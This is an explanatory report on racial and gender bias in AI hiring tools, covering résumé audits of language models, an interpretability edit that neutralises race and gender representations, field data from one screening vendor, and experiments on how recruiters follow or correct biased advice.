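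Comparing the people already hired is easier but tells the employer less. The table implies that 89 percent of those selected from B would be qualified, against 80 percent from A, because B's applicants had to meet a higher standard. With 30 people from one group and 60 from the other, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The difference would disappear if the managers who underrated B also judged the new employees.

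A work sample measures what people can do now, but an employer choosing trainees needs to know what they could learn. To find out, it would have to train some of the people it would normally reject and see how well they learn.

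## Whether corrected models end up fair or biased the other way

An audit study can expose bias even when an employer can't trust its records, because it compares groups with the same qualifications. In a résumé audit, researchers submit identical résumés under names that people associate with different groups, such as white men, Black men or women, and compare the responses.

Economists first used the method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which white-sounding names got 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. In a 2022 study, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, and the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for white-sounding names.

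Researchers now run the same test on language models, which shows what developers' efforts to remove bias have achieved. Most chat models released since 2024 lean slightly towards women, and many do the same for Black applicants. But the direction of the bias can change with the model and with how the employer asks for a judgment. Even a model that leans neither way on average can reverse many individual decisions when the applicant's name changes.

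### How an audit measures a gap

Gao and colleagues told 14 models to act as an HR manager and answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. This gave them 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a typically white or a typically Black name. A pair in which both candidates get the same answer adds nothing to the gap, so:

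gap = (pairs where only the white name gets a yes − pairs where only the Black name does) / all pairs

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, these counts were 953 and 443. The difference of 510 is 2.1 percent of all pairs, so white names had an advantage of 2.1 percentage points. A model with no preference should have split the 1,396 pairs with different answers about evenly, and chance would almost never produce a gap this large.

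### Retrieval models favoured white men

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which white-associated names came out ahead in 85.1 percent of tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. Men's names led in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. White men led Black men in every test that compared them.

These were retrieval models, which turn a text into a long list of numbers and are trained to give related texts similar lists. Wilson and Caliskan converted job descriptions and résumés this way, picked the 10 percent of résumés most similar to each description, and checked whose names were on them. The models didn't write answers about who was qualified, as a chatbot would, so they produced none of the output that alignment training shapes.

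The 85.1 percent is the share of tests in which white names led. A test counts the same whether the lead was narrow or wide, so the figure does not mean that white applicants took 85 percent of the places. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the makeup of the US population, so some of the preference may be for familiar names. Black applicants would lose out either way, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix it.

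### Chat models mostly favour women

An, Huang and colleagues found a different pattern in chat models (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). They had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, with experience, education and skills assigned at random. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

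GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points above white men with the same qualifications, white women 0.22 above and Black men 0.30 below. These differences matter only near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants, a Black woman's chance of advancing would rise by 1.7 percentage points and a Black man's would fall by 1.4.

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate suited the job better. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and all 22 favoured women. Adding a line stating each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9 percent.

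The order of the CVs mattered more than gender. The models picked the first candidate listed 63.5 percent of the time. If the preferences for the first candidate and for women combine independently, a woman would be chosen about 70 percent of the time when listed first and about 43 percent when listed second, so the models would choose mostly men if a recruiter always listed the man first.

In Gao and colleagues' audit, only GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and the others showed little or no gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap in favour of women, at 5.8 points.

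The audit includes four models from 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had almost no gap by race or gender. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 favoured Black names by 0.7 to 1.6 points and women by 0.2 to 0.7. Gao and colleagues suggest that training first pushed models past neutrality and has since brought them back towards it, but only OpenAI's models clearly fit that account.

### What can reverse the result

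The audits asked models to do different things:

| Audit | Task | Gender favoured | Race favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank résumés by similarity to a job description | Usually men | Usually white |
| An and colleagues | Score one résumé from 0 to 100 | Women | Depended on gender |
| Rozado | Choose between two CVs | Women | Not tested |
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no about one candidate | Men for GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly women after that | White for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black or neither after that |

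GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured women when An and colleagues asked it for a score, and men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no, which is the clearest sign that method matters. OpenAI updated the model several times under the same name, so the two teams may have used different versions. The tests also covered different candidates. In the yes-or-no test the model accepted 91 percent of candidates, so a name could change the outcome only for the weakest. If the scores had a cutoff of 80, a name would change the outcome for fairly strong candidates. A model could favour men among the weakest candidates and women among the fairly strong ones.

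GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only 2023 model in Gao and colleagues' audit, and An and colleagues found that it already favoured women. This weakens the claim that models reversed direction after 2023.

Comparing candidates side by side also reveals preferences that barely appear when models score them separately. When Rozado asked the same models to rate each CV on its own from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible, and no single model showed a significant one. The CVs were closely matched, so even a very slight preference could often decide a forced choice. Such a preference should matter less when one candidate is clearly better. An employer could reduce this bias by having the model score candidates one at a time, though it might return if the employer then asked the model to pick from the top five.

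The results also depend on which jobs are tested. Rozado found that models favoured women in all 70 occupations, but more strongly in those where more women already work. So a general preference for women can exist alongside the old stereotypes. In heavily male occupations, the models Rozado tested still slightly preferred women, but the 2026 study of CVs written by language models found that women scored lower than men.

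None of these audits compared a model before and after alignment training, so they can't show that the training caused the lean. Gao and colleagues see a hint of a common cause, because models that favour Black names also tend to favour women. But this pattern depends entirely on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the correlation is about zero across the other 12 models with results for both. An and colleagues' results don't fit simple overcorrection either, since a model that had learned to favour disadvantaged groups would not mark down Black men.

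### Bias that appears with a real employer's details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether an instruction not to discriminate still works when the prompt resembles a real employer's. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real IT résumés and tried four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had average race gaps of about 1 point or less.

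They then told the models that the job was at Meta and gave them its locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The gaps grew to 8.9 points for Claude, 8.4 for Gemini and 6.6 for GPT-4o, all in favour of Black candidates. Women also gained an advantage over men, usually a smaller one.

One of the four instructions explicitly forbade discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups, but Gemini still accepted Black candidates 10.8 points more often under it. Meta's description included phrases about diversity, but the gaps remained similar in size without them. A description of Palantir, a data-analysis company, produced bias in the same direction.

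When Karvonen and Marks asked for a short explanation before each decision, the gap shrank to between about 0 and 4 points. It rose again, to between 5 and 8, when they also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. (They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet here, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name and pronouns changed. The model never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. In one case, it noted the same military background and unpolished formatting in both versions of a résumé, but it accepted Tamika Williams despite these concerns and cited them in rejecting Todd Baker. A recruiter who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to doubt it.

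### Editing how a model represents race and gender

Instructions had failed, so Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models themselves. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates through a series of layers. The researchers gave each model a separate set of invented scenarios and recorded its average numbers for Black and for white people. The rescaled difference between these averages is a direction that tracks race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

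While the model screened résumés, they moved every list of numbers to a neutral point along each direction:

edited v = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the list of numbers, u is the direction, v·u is how far v lies along it, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages are 3 for one group and 1 for the other, b is 2. A résumé at 2.8 under one name and 1.2 under another moves to 2 in both cases, so the two versions no longer differ along that direction.

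The edit requires access to the model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks applied it to four models that anyone can download. The gaps below are in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, with the favoured group named.

| Model | Gap, simple prompt | Gap, Meta's details | Gap after edit | Accepted before edit | Accepted after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 (Black) | 2.1 (Black) | 0.5 (white) | 79.6% | 79.3% |
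| Gemma-3 12B | 0.7 (white) | 10.3 (Black) | 0.3 (Black) | 53.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 (Black) | 3.9 (Black) | 0.5 (Black) | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 (Black) | 11.6 (Black) | 0.6 (white) | 39.7% | 32.9% |

The acceptance rates may partly explain why realistic details matter. With the simple prompt, all four models accepted at least 85 percent of candidates, so a preference could change few decisions. Adding Meta's details made Gemma-3 12B and Mistral much more selective, and those two then showed by far the largest gaps. An employer that tests a tool on easy cases may therefore underestimate its bias.

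The edit clearly reduced the race gap, even in a test where a name filter could not have helped. In that test, Karvonen and Marks left the names out and added membership of a college alumni network. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate was 7.6 points higher for candidates linked to two historically Black colleges than for those linked to Georgetown or Emory. After the edit, the rate was 2.2 points higher for the Georgetown and Emory candidates. If differences in the colleges' prestige had caused the original gap, an edit based only on race and gender would not have removed most of it.

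After the edit, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose above its old rates for both Black and white candidates. If the edit had only removed a preference, the new rate should have fallen between the two. The edit also lowered that model's score on a standard test of general knowledge by 3.7 points, while the other three models lost about 1 point or less.

Nobody appears to have published a similar test on 2026 models. Gao and colleagues' prompt named the company but didn't describe its culture or tell the model to be selective. The small gaps they found in 2026 models might grow if an employer added those details.

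### One vendor's tool at 156 employers

Audits with invented candidates show how a model responds to a name, but not what happens to real applicants. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that the vendor Pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

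Pymetrics assesses applicants through online games instead of résumés. The games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a model recommends applicants based on how their play compares with that of the employer's current staff. The tool belongs with the corrected models because Pymetrics set out to remove bias from each model before release.

Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The selection-rate ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. But employers hire for particular jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the ratio for each position. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

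On that measure, 82 of the 772 positions with enough data had adverse impact against Black applicants, and 47 of 883 had it against Asian applicants. The 82 positions received 25.87 percent of all applications from Black applicants, and the 47 received 14.74 percent of those from Asian applicants. These shares may be high for so few positions partly because a gap reaches statistical significance more easily in a position with many applicants.

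Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the masking with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but seldom for finance jobs, and the two patterns cancel out. Gaps can cancel this way, but large ones in the opposite direction were rare here, and only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact against white applicants. Masking can also occur when many positions with small gaps dilute a few with large ones.

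Pooling results across jobs can even hide a gap that exists in every job. Suppose a tool selects 40 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants for a demanding job, and 80 and 60 percent for an easier one. The Black selection rate is 0.75 times the white rate in both jobs. Now suppose there are 200 applicants from each group. 150 white applicants try for the demanding job and 50 for the easier one, while the numbers are reversed for Black applicants. The tool selects 100 white applicants and 105 Black applicants in total, so the pooled figures make it look slightly biased against white people.

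Bommasani and colleagues calculate that 11,513 more applications from Black applicants, about 7 percent of their total, would have succeeded if the tool had recommended Black applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group. For Asian applicants, the figure is 29,320, or about 4 percent. The 25.87 percent does not measure how many of Black applicants' applications the tool wrongly rejected. The researchers had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they can't say how much of these shortfalls was group bias. About 60 percent of applicants did not report their race, which probably hides some affected positions.

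### What Pymetrics tested before release

Pymetrics (2023) said in a white paper that it proactively debiased each of its algorithms to comply with EEOC rules. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined how the company did this in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), an audit that Pymetrics paid for.

Pymetrics trained each client's model by comparing the game results of 50 to 100 high-performing employees with those of a sample of other players. It then tested the model on a separate group of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial and ethnic group. The lowest group's pass rate had to be at least four-fifths of the highest group's, both when the top half of players passed and when only the top 30 percent did. If a model failed, a data scientist looked for a different combination of game measures that predicted well and met the threshold. If none did, the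 company released no model.

Wilson and colleagues found that the code did what the company said it did. They tried to get a biased model past the checks by supplying manipulated employee data, and failed every time.

Pymetrics tested every standard model on a reference group rather than on the people who applied for each position. Applicants to an investment bank may play the games differently from a balanced sample of past players, and a model that scored 0.82 on the reference group had little margin for such a difference. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions, so one test often had to cover several applicant pools. The company said it kept checking its models on real applicants after release, but Wilson and colleagues did not audit those checks.

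There may be other explanations, since some clients had customized models and Bommasani and colleagues used a different cutoff from the one in the release test. Whatever the cause, a correction that worked on its test data still left large gaps in some jobs, and those gaps favored the same groups that human bias usually favors.

The release test also covered race and gender separately. When Bommasani and colleagues combined them, 43.8 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase from combining them comes from the method, because each group's selection rate is compared with the highest one, and dividing people into more groups tends to raise that highest rate.

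### When many employers share a vendor

Employers that use the same vendor may also turn away the same people. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one bad session could affect a whole job search. It also used 42 of its models to screen applicants for more than one company.

The tool rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If its decisions were independent at that rate, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would get no recommendation, but 10 percent got none. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation, compared with about one in 6,000 if the decisions were independent. More people were rejected for every position they applied to than expected even under Bommasani and colleagues' baseline, which accounts for the different rejection rates of the positions people chose.

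They also ran 939 applicants' results through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But when the researchers limited people to jobs like those they had applied for, it took 25 applications each before fewer than one in 1,000 people were rejected everywhere. It would have taken 10 if the models' decisions had been independent of each other.

This doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections. Some applicants are weaker than others, and careful employers working separately would often reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections were close to independent in the 2022 study of 108 companies. But that study's designers had made its fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which makes independent decisions much less surprising.

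Any correction matters more when firms share a vendor. If separate recruiters have different biases, an applicant who loses out at one firm may do better at the next. A shared tool that scores an applicant too low, whether because of an old stereotype or an overcorrection, can do so at every firm that uses it.

### What an average near zero can hide

GPT-5.4 mini had a race gap of only 0.1 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, but changing the name changed its answer in 1,775 pairs, or 7 percent. It favored the white name in 871 of these pairs and the Black name in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, had a gap of 0.2 points and gave different answers in 12 percent of pairs. Because it accepted only about 13 percent of candidates, roughly 44 percent of the white-named candidates it accepted would have been rejected under the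 paired Black name.

Race may not explain these reversals, because a model's answers can also depend on the particular name or vary slightly when a question is repeated. Gao and colleagues used the setting that minimizes this random variation, but they did not report how often an answer changed between two white names. If those changes were as common as the reversals, the model would be unreliable but not racially biased. An applicant who lost an interview because of her name would still be harmed, even if other applicants' names had helped them.

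Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a related problem when a model summarizes résumés for someone else to judge. They analysed nearly a million summaries by four models. Changing the name left the facts largely stable but slightly altered the evaluative language, mostly in the most extreme cases. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, those decisions shifted in both directions. An audit that looks only for an average advantage could miss this.

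An average can also hide biases that run in opposite directions. In An and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Black candidates scored only 0.07 points below white candidates overall, but Black men scored 0.30 below white men and Black women scored 0.16 above white women. After Karvonen and Marks's edit, Gemma-3 12B's gender gap averaged 0.7 points in favour of women across four instructions. Under one anti-bias instruction it favoured women by 5.4 points, and under another it favoured men by 3.2. Each rate comes from only about 220 applications, so chance may explain some of this difference, but an employer would use only one of the four instructions.

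An employer checking whether its tool is fair should therefore test it on one job at a time, with the prompt it uses in practice, and look at results for combinations of race and gender, such as Black men and Black women. It should also count how many decisions change when it swaps a candidate's name for one from another group, and compare that with how many change when both names come from the same group.

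## Whether people follow, resist or repair a tool's bias

Résumé audits test a model on its own, but at many companies a person still makes the final choice. A tool that mirrors human bias does little harm if that person undoes the bias it adds, but there is little point in building corrections into a tool if the person undoes those too.

A rough formula helps in comparing the evidence. Suppose a recruiter blends her own judgment with the tool's advice and gives the advice a weight of w:

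final gap = (1 − w) × recruiter's own gap + w × tool's gap

A gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. Suppose a recruiter working alone selects men 10 percentage points more often than equally good women, and the tool treats them alike. The final gap is 2 points if the weight she gives the tool, w, is 0.8, and 8 points if w is 0.2. If the tool reproduces her bias exactly, the gap stays at 10 points whatever weight she gives it. If the tool overcorrects by favouring women by 5 points and w is 0.8, the final gap is 2 points in favour of women.

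The formula assumes that people give the advice the same weight whichever group it favours and that using the tool doesn't change their own judgment, but neither is always true.

### Advice that people mostly followed

The strongest evidence that people follow biased advice comes from *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), in which 528 people in the US screened invented candidates for 16 jobs. Half the jobs were well paid, such as sales engineer, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men. Two of the men were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and earlier raters had judged these four men's CVs about equally good. The fifth man was plainly unqualified. The researchers discarded any scenario in which someone picked him, as well as some early scenarios in which, by mistake, the advice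 included candidates in the wrong proportions. In each of the remaining 1,526 scenarios, the participant had picked either both white candidates and one of the others, or one white candidate and both of the others.

The researchers simulated the AI's advice so that they could control its bias. The strongly biased version recommended both members of one group and neither member of the other. The moderate version either favoured white candidates about as often as real retrieval models do or favoured the others by the same amount. These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

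| Advice | How often it favoured white candidates | How often participants picked both white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately for the others | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly for the others | 0% | 9% |

Strong advice moved participants about four-fifths of the way from 49 percent to the tool's own rate, in either direction (w was about 0.8), and moderate advice moved them about the whole way (w was about 1). Participants accepted advice that went against the usual stereotype as readily as advice that fitted it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct bias, but people would probably pass on an overcorrection too.

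Each participant picked three of the four qualified men, so the less favoured group always got at least one place, and the 90 percent is not white candidates' share of the places. At 90 percent, a white candidate had a 95 percent chance of selection, compared with 55 percent for each of the others. The ratio of these selection rates is 0.58, well below the four-fifths threshold.

Some participants said afterwards that the advice had not been important to them. Their decisions changed by an average of only 4 percentage points when the advice strongly favoured the stereotypical choice, but by 49 when it strongly favoured the opposite choice. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist the kind of bias they know to look for, which would leave them open to any other kind.

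Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair ideas, in this case racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first chose against the stereotype about 13 percentage points more often, for example by preferring Black candidates for well-paid jobs. This result is only suggestive, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. People's test scores did not predict their choices, so any benefit probably came from being reminded about stereotypes.

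The study's design made the advice easy to follow. The candidates were about equally good, so accepting a recommendation never meant giving up a better candidate. Participants also earned the same amount whichever candidate they picked. A recruiter who has to work with the new engineer has more reason to question a bad recommendation.

The participants also showed no clear racial bias before they saw any advice. The experiment therefore shows how a tool can introduce bias into fair decisions, but it doesn't test whether a fair tool can reduce bias that people already have. Some field evidence suggests that it can. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) summarizes research on hiring in the technology sector in which evaluators scored women lower when they could see names. Giving the evaluators an AI system's scores closed the gap, even with names visible.

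### People who kept their own counsel

Professionals may be harder to influence. A European Commission study tested 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from a discriminatory AI system and others from one programmed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2024), a Commission research group, reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), they were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it. This is consistent with a small w in the formula. The professionals' independence limited both the harm a biased tool could do and the benefit of a fair one.

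Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, found the same trade-off in an experiment with 63 business students. The students reviewed 100 real loan applications over ten rounds, earning 20 cents for each correct decision and losing 40 cents for approving a loan that went bad. The researchers randomly split the applicants into two invented groups, Purple and Orange. Some students worked with a biased AI system that wrongly rejected 60 percent of the good Purple applicants but 20 percent of the good Orange ones, and made the opposite error with bad loans. Others worked with a system that treated the groups equally.

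The biased system had gaps of 40 percentage points in both kinds of error. Students who used it had gaps only 8 and 10 points wider than students who used the fair system, so w was between 0.2 and 0.26. They also improved with practice, and in the last five rounds their decisions earned the lender about $4,500 more per round than the biased system's would have. But students were also willing to overrule the fair system, and those who used it earned about $2,400 less per round than it would have earned alone.

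The students may have been reacting to the system's errors rather than its bias, since the biased system was right 60 percent of the time and the fair one 80 percent. They trusted the biased system less but rated it nearly as fair as the fair one. The experiment also cannot show what people do when a tool's bias matches their own, because nobody has an existing bias about Purple applicants.

### Recruiters and recommendations at Jobindex

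In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. The recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, a recommender has first shown them a list of 100 candidates for each job, which they can view or skip. Over 27 months and 58,765 jobs, recruiters viewed the recommendations for 37,070 jobs and skipped them for 21,695.

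Kaya and Bogers used a version of the selection-rate ratio, dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. They call it conditional demographic parity because the comparison can be limited to people who meet some condition, such as being qualified for the job. In the main results, though, the only condition was having a CV online that month. Extra vacancies for electricians, who are mostly men, could therefore lower the ratio even if no recruiter treated women unfairly.

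| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recommender's top picks, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| Of these, from the list itself | 0.791 |
| Of these, from the recruiters' own later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters and the recommender together scored 0.854, better than either did alone (0.813 and 0.699). Simple blending can't explain this, because an average can't be higher than both scores. Kaya and Bogers think looking at the recommendations somehow improved the recruiters' later searches.

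But the recruiters decided when to look, often according to a job's sector and how hard it seemed to fill. The recommender produced a list for every job, whether or not anyone looked at it, so its lists can be used to check whether this matters. Its top picks had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.699 on average over all jobs, which implies a ratio of about 0.68 in the jobs where they didn't look. The two sets of jobs therefore already differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted, and the recruiters' results differed by 0.04. For the full lists of 100, the same calculation gives a difference of nearly 0.05. The apparent benefit of combining the two may therefore come mostly from which jobs recruiters chose to look at the lists for.

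There is better evidence that recruiters repaired some of the recommender's bias, because this comparison uses the same jobs. If they had contacted its top picks, the ratio would have been 0.710, but it was 0.791 among the people they did contact from the list. The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely, from 0.650 among the candidates they saw on the list to 0.743 among those whose CVs they opened.

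Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so it isn't obvious how they did this. They may have guessed some candidates' gender from the text, or judged experience more fairly than the recommender did. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the recommender learned its bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, recruiters were correcting a bias left in the data by decisions made before those details were hidden.

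The repair was incomplete and may have varied by occupation. Recruiters contacted women with childcare CVs at 0.73 times the men's rate, although most of those CVs were women's. In executive management, where men had three-quarters of the CVs, recruiters contacted women at 1.39 times the men's rate. They contacted women at a lower rate than men in most of the 87 job categories. Lists with more women did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, but Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

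### Gender-balanced shortlists

A tool can also correct bias by changing who is on the shortlist without telling the recruiter whom to prefer, as LinkedIn's re-ranking did. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of what people do with such lists. More than 4,900 people each read eight short biographies for one of 14 occupations and ranked the four candidates they would recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned men's and women's names and pronouns to the biographies.

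When four of the eight candidates were women, someone who ignored gender would pick all four women only once in 70 tries, so one or two people in a group of 100 participants should do so by chance. When the job was obstetrician-gynaecologist, 16 participants picked all four women.

When the shortlist was half women, people recommended men and women about equally in most occupations, even for plumbers and orthopaedic surgeons, about 95 percent of whom are men in the US. But women received 60 percent of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58 percent of those for nannies, while men had a smaller advantage among urologists and dermatologists. The preference for women as nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists persisted when Peng and colleagues made the list one-quarter or three-quarters women. Correcting a shortlist therefore seems to correct the final choices where people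 have no strong preference, but where they have one, they can reapply it to whatever list they get.

Some of these preferences may not count as group bias. Many participants said a friend would rather see a female doctor about women's health, and a patient's comfort is arguably part of a doctor's job. This argument is harder to apply to nannies.

The balanced totals also hid some disagreement. In some occupations, men and women had opposite preferences that cancelled out. If an employer had one recruiter for each vacancy, those preferences would not cancel out in any single decision.

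### Why the results differ

People gave biased advice a weight of about 0.8 in Wilson and colleagues' CV-screening experiment, but only 0.2 to 0.26 in Luong and colleagues' loan-review experiment. One likely reason is that the loan reviewers lost money when they followed bad advice, and saw after each round which loans had gone bad. The CV screeners had nothing to lose and never learned whether they had chosen well.

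When people see the AI's advice may matter too. The loan reviewers decided on each application before they saw the AI's prediction, whereas the CV screeners saw the recommendations alongside the CVs. A tool probably has less influence on people who have already made a decision.

A Jobindex recruiter who disliked the list could search the rest of the database, but a screener in the American experiment had only four plausible candidates to choose from. The recruiters also could not see anyone's gender, while the screeners could easily tell candidates' race from names and student groups. A tool's bias may be easier to repair when the person checking it isn't responding to the same identity cue.

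These studies changed too many things at once to show which matters most. A useful next experiment would repeat the CV screening with one candidate clearly better than the rest, have the tool recommend somebody else, and pay participants for choosing well. If most people still followed the tool, equal candidates and flat pay would not explain why.

Ordinary hiring has some of the conditions that encourage people to follow a tool. Recruiters are often short of time, and employers seldom find out how rejected applicants would have done. A company could easily copy one part of the loan experiment by having recruiters record their own choices before they see the tool's. But this would also make recruiters less likely to accept the tool's corrections.

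### Bias that grows with use

Using a tool can also change the judgments people make for themselves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. An AI system trained on their answers labeled sets "sad" 65 percent of the time.

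The bias grew from 53 to 65 percent because such a system learns to minimize its errors. If it can't tell two sets of faces apart and 53 percent of the training answers are "sad", it makes the fewest mistakes by always answering "sad". A system that gave probabilities could report 53 percent, but one that has to give a single answer exaggerates the bias. To check this, the researchers trained the system on random answers with the same small bias, and it called every set sad. When they added the bias to accurate answers instead, it did not grow. Hiring records are noisy, so a tool trained to copy them could become more biased than the recruiters it copies.

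New participants then worked with the biased system. On each set, they answered first, saw the system's answer and could change their own. They had answered "sad" half the time before using the system, but by the last round, 61 percent of their initial answers were "sad". Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no such increase. One reason is that participants changed their answer in 33 percent of cases when it differed from the AI system's, but in only 11 percent when it differed from a person's.

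Another experiment was closer to hiring than the one with sad faces. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85 percent of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants more often chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager.

This weakens the argument that a tool that mirrors human bias leaves things as they are. If a recruiter's own gap grew from 10 points to 12 in the year after the tool was introduced, a developer who then retrained the tool on her recent decisions would copy the larger gap. The loan reviewers, however, improved with practice, perhaps because they learned which loans had gone bad as well as what the AI had predicted.

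### People who decide not to apply

A screening tool can also affect who applies. Irlenbusch and colleagues tested this with 1,191 people in the UK. Participants did a short arithmetic task and wrote a brief application about their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. They then chose between a guaranteed £4 and applying for a "job" that paid £16 if their application ranked first out of four and nothing otherwise. Someone who cared only about average earnings should apply if their chance of ranking first is above 25 percent.

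Each participant made this choice for four kinds of evaluation, in which the applications were scored by: a person alone, GPT-4o alone, a person given GPT-4o's scores, or GPT-4o given a person's scores. When GPT-4o alone replaced a person alone, the share of women who applied fell from 33.4 to 28.8 percent and the share of men from 33.1 to 30.0 percent.

The effect came mainly from people who had avoided a competitive payment scheme earlier in the experiment. Among these less competitive participants, applications fell by 4.2 points for women and 4.5 points for men, so the women were not unusually averse to AI. Both groups expected GPT-4o to give them 5.9 out of 10 on average, but it gave the women 6.2 and the men 4.9, so the women had more to lose by staying away. Some capable women therefore avoided an assessment that would have scored them well, the same kind of self-exclusion that kept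 Ruth off the ballot.

Letting a person make the final decision after seeing GPT-4o's scores brought the less competitive men back into the applicant pool, but not the women. Whether evaluators knew an applicant's gender had no detectable effect on who applied.

In the field experiments in the technology sector, by contrast, AI assessment attracted women, who tended to believe it would be more objective than people. In the British experiment, men and women were about equally willing to face a human evaluator, so there was little fear of human prejudice that AI could relieve. Irlenbusch and colleagues also point out that applicants may infer something about a real company from its use of AI, besides learning who will judge them.

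### Whether people think AI is impartial

Rejected applicants can help repair a tool's bias by challenging its decisions, but they may be less inclined to challenge a decision made by AI than one made by a person. Chao and Choi ran six experiments with more than 2,500 people, who imagined a dispute at work with a bonus or promotion at stake. Participants thought a favourable decision was fair whether a manager or an AI system had made it. They thought an unfavourable decision was fairer when it came from AI, and were more willing to accept it, because they saw AI as less emotional and more impartial. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often reproduce human biases.

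People can think AI is impartial and still not want it to judge them. In the British experiment, every group expected GPT-4o to score them about 0.7 points lower than a person would. People care about their chance of winning when they decide whether to apply, and about whether the process was fair once they have lost.

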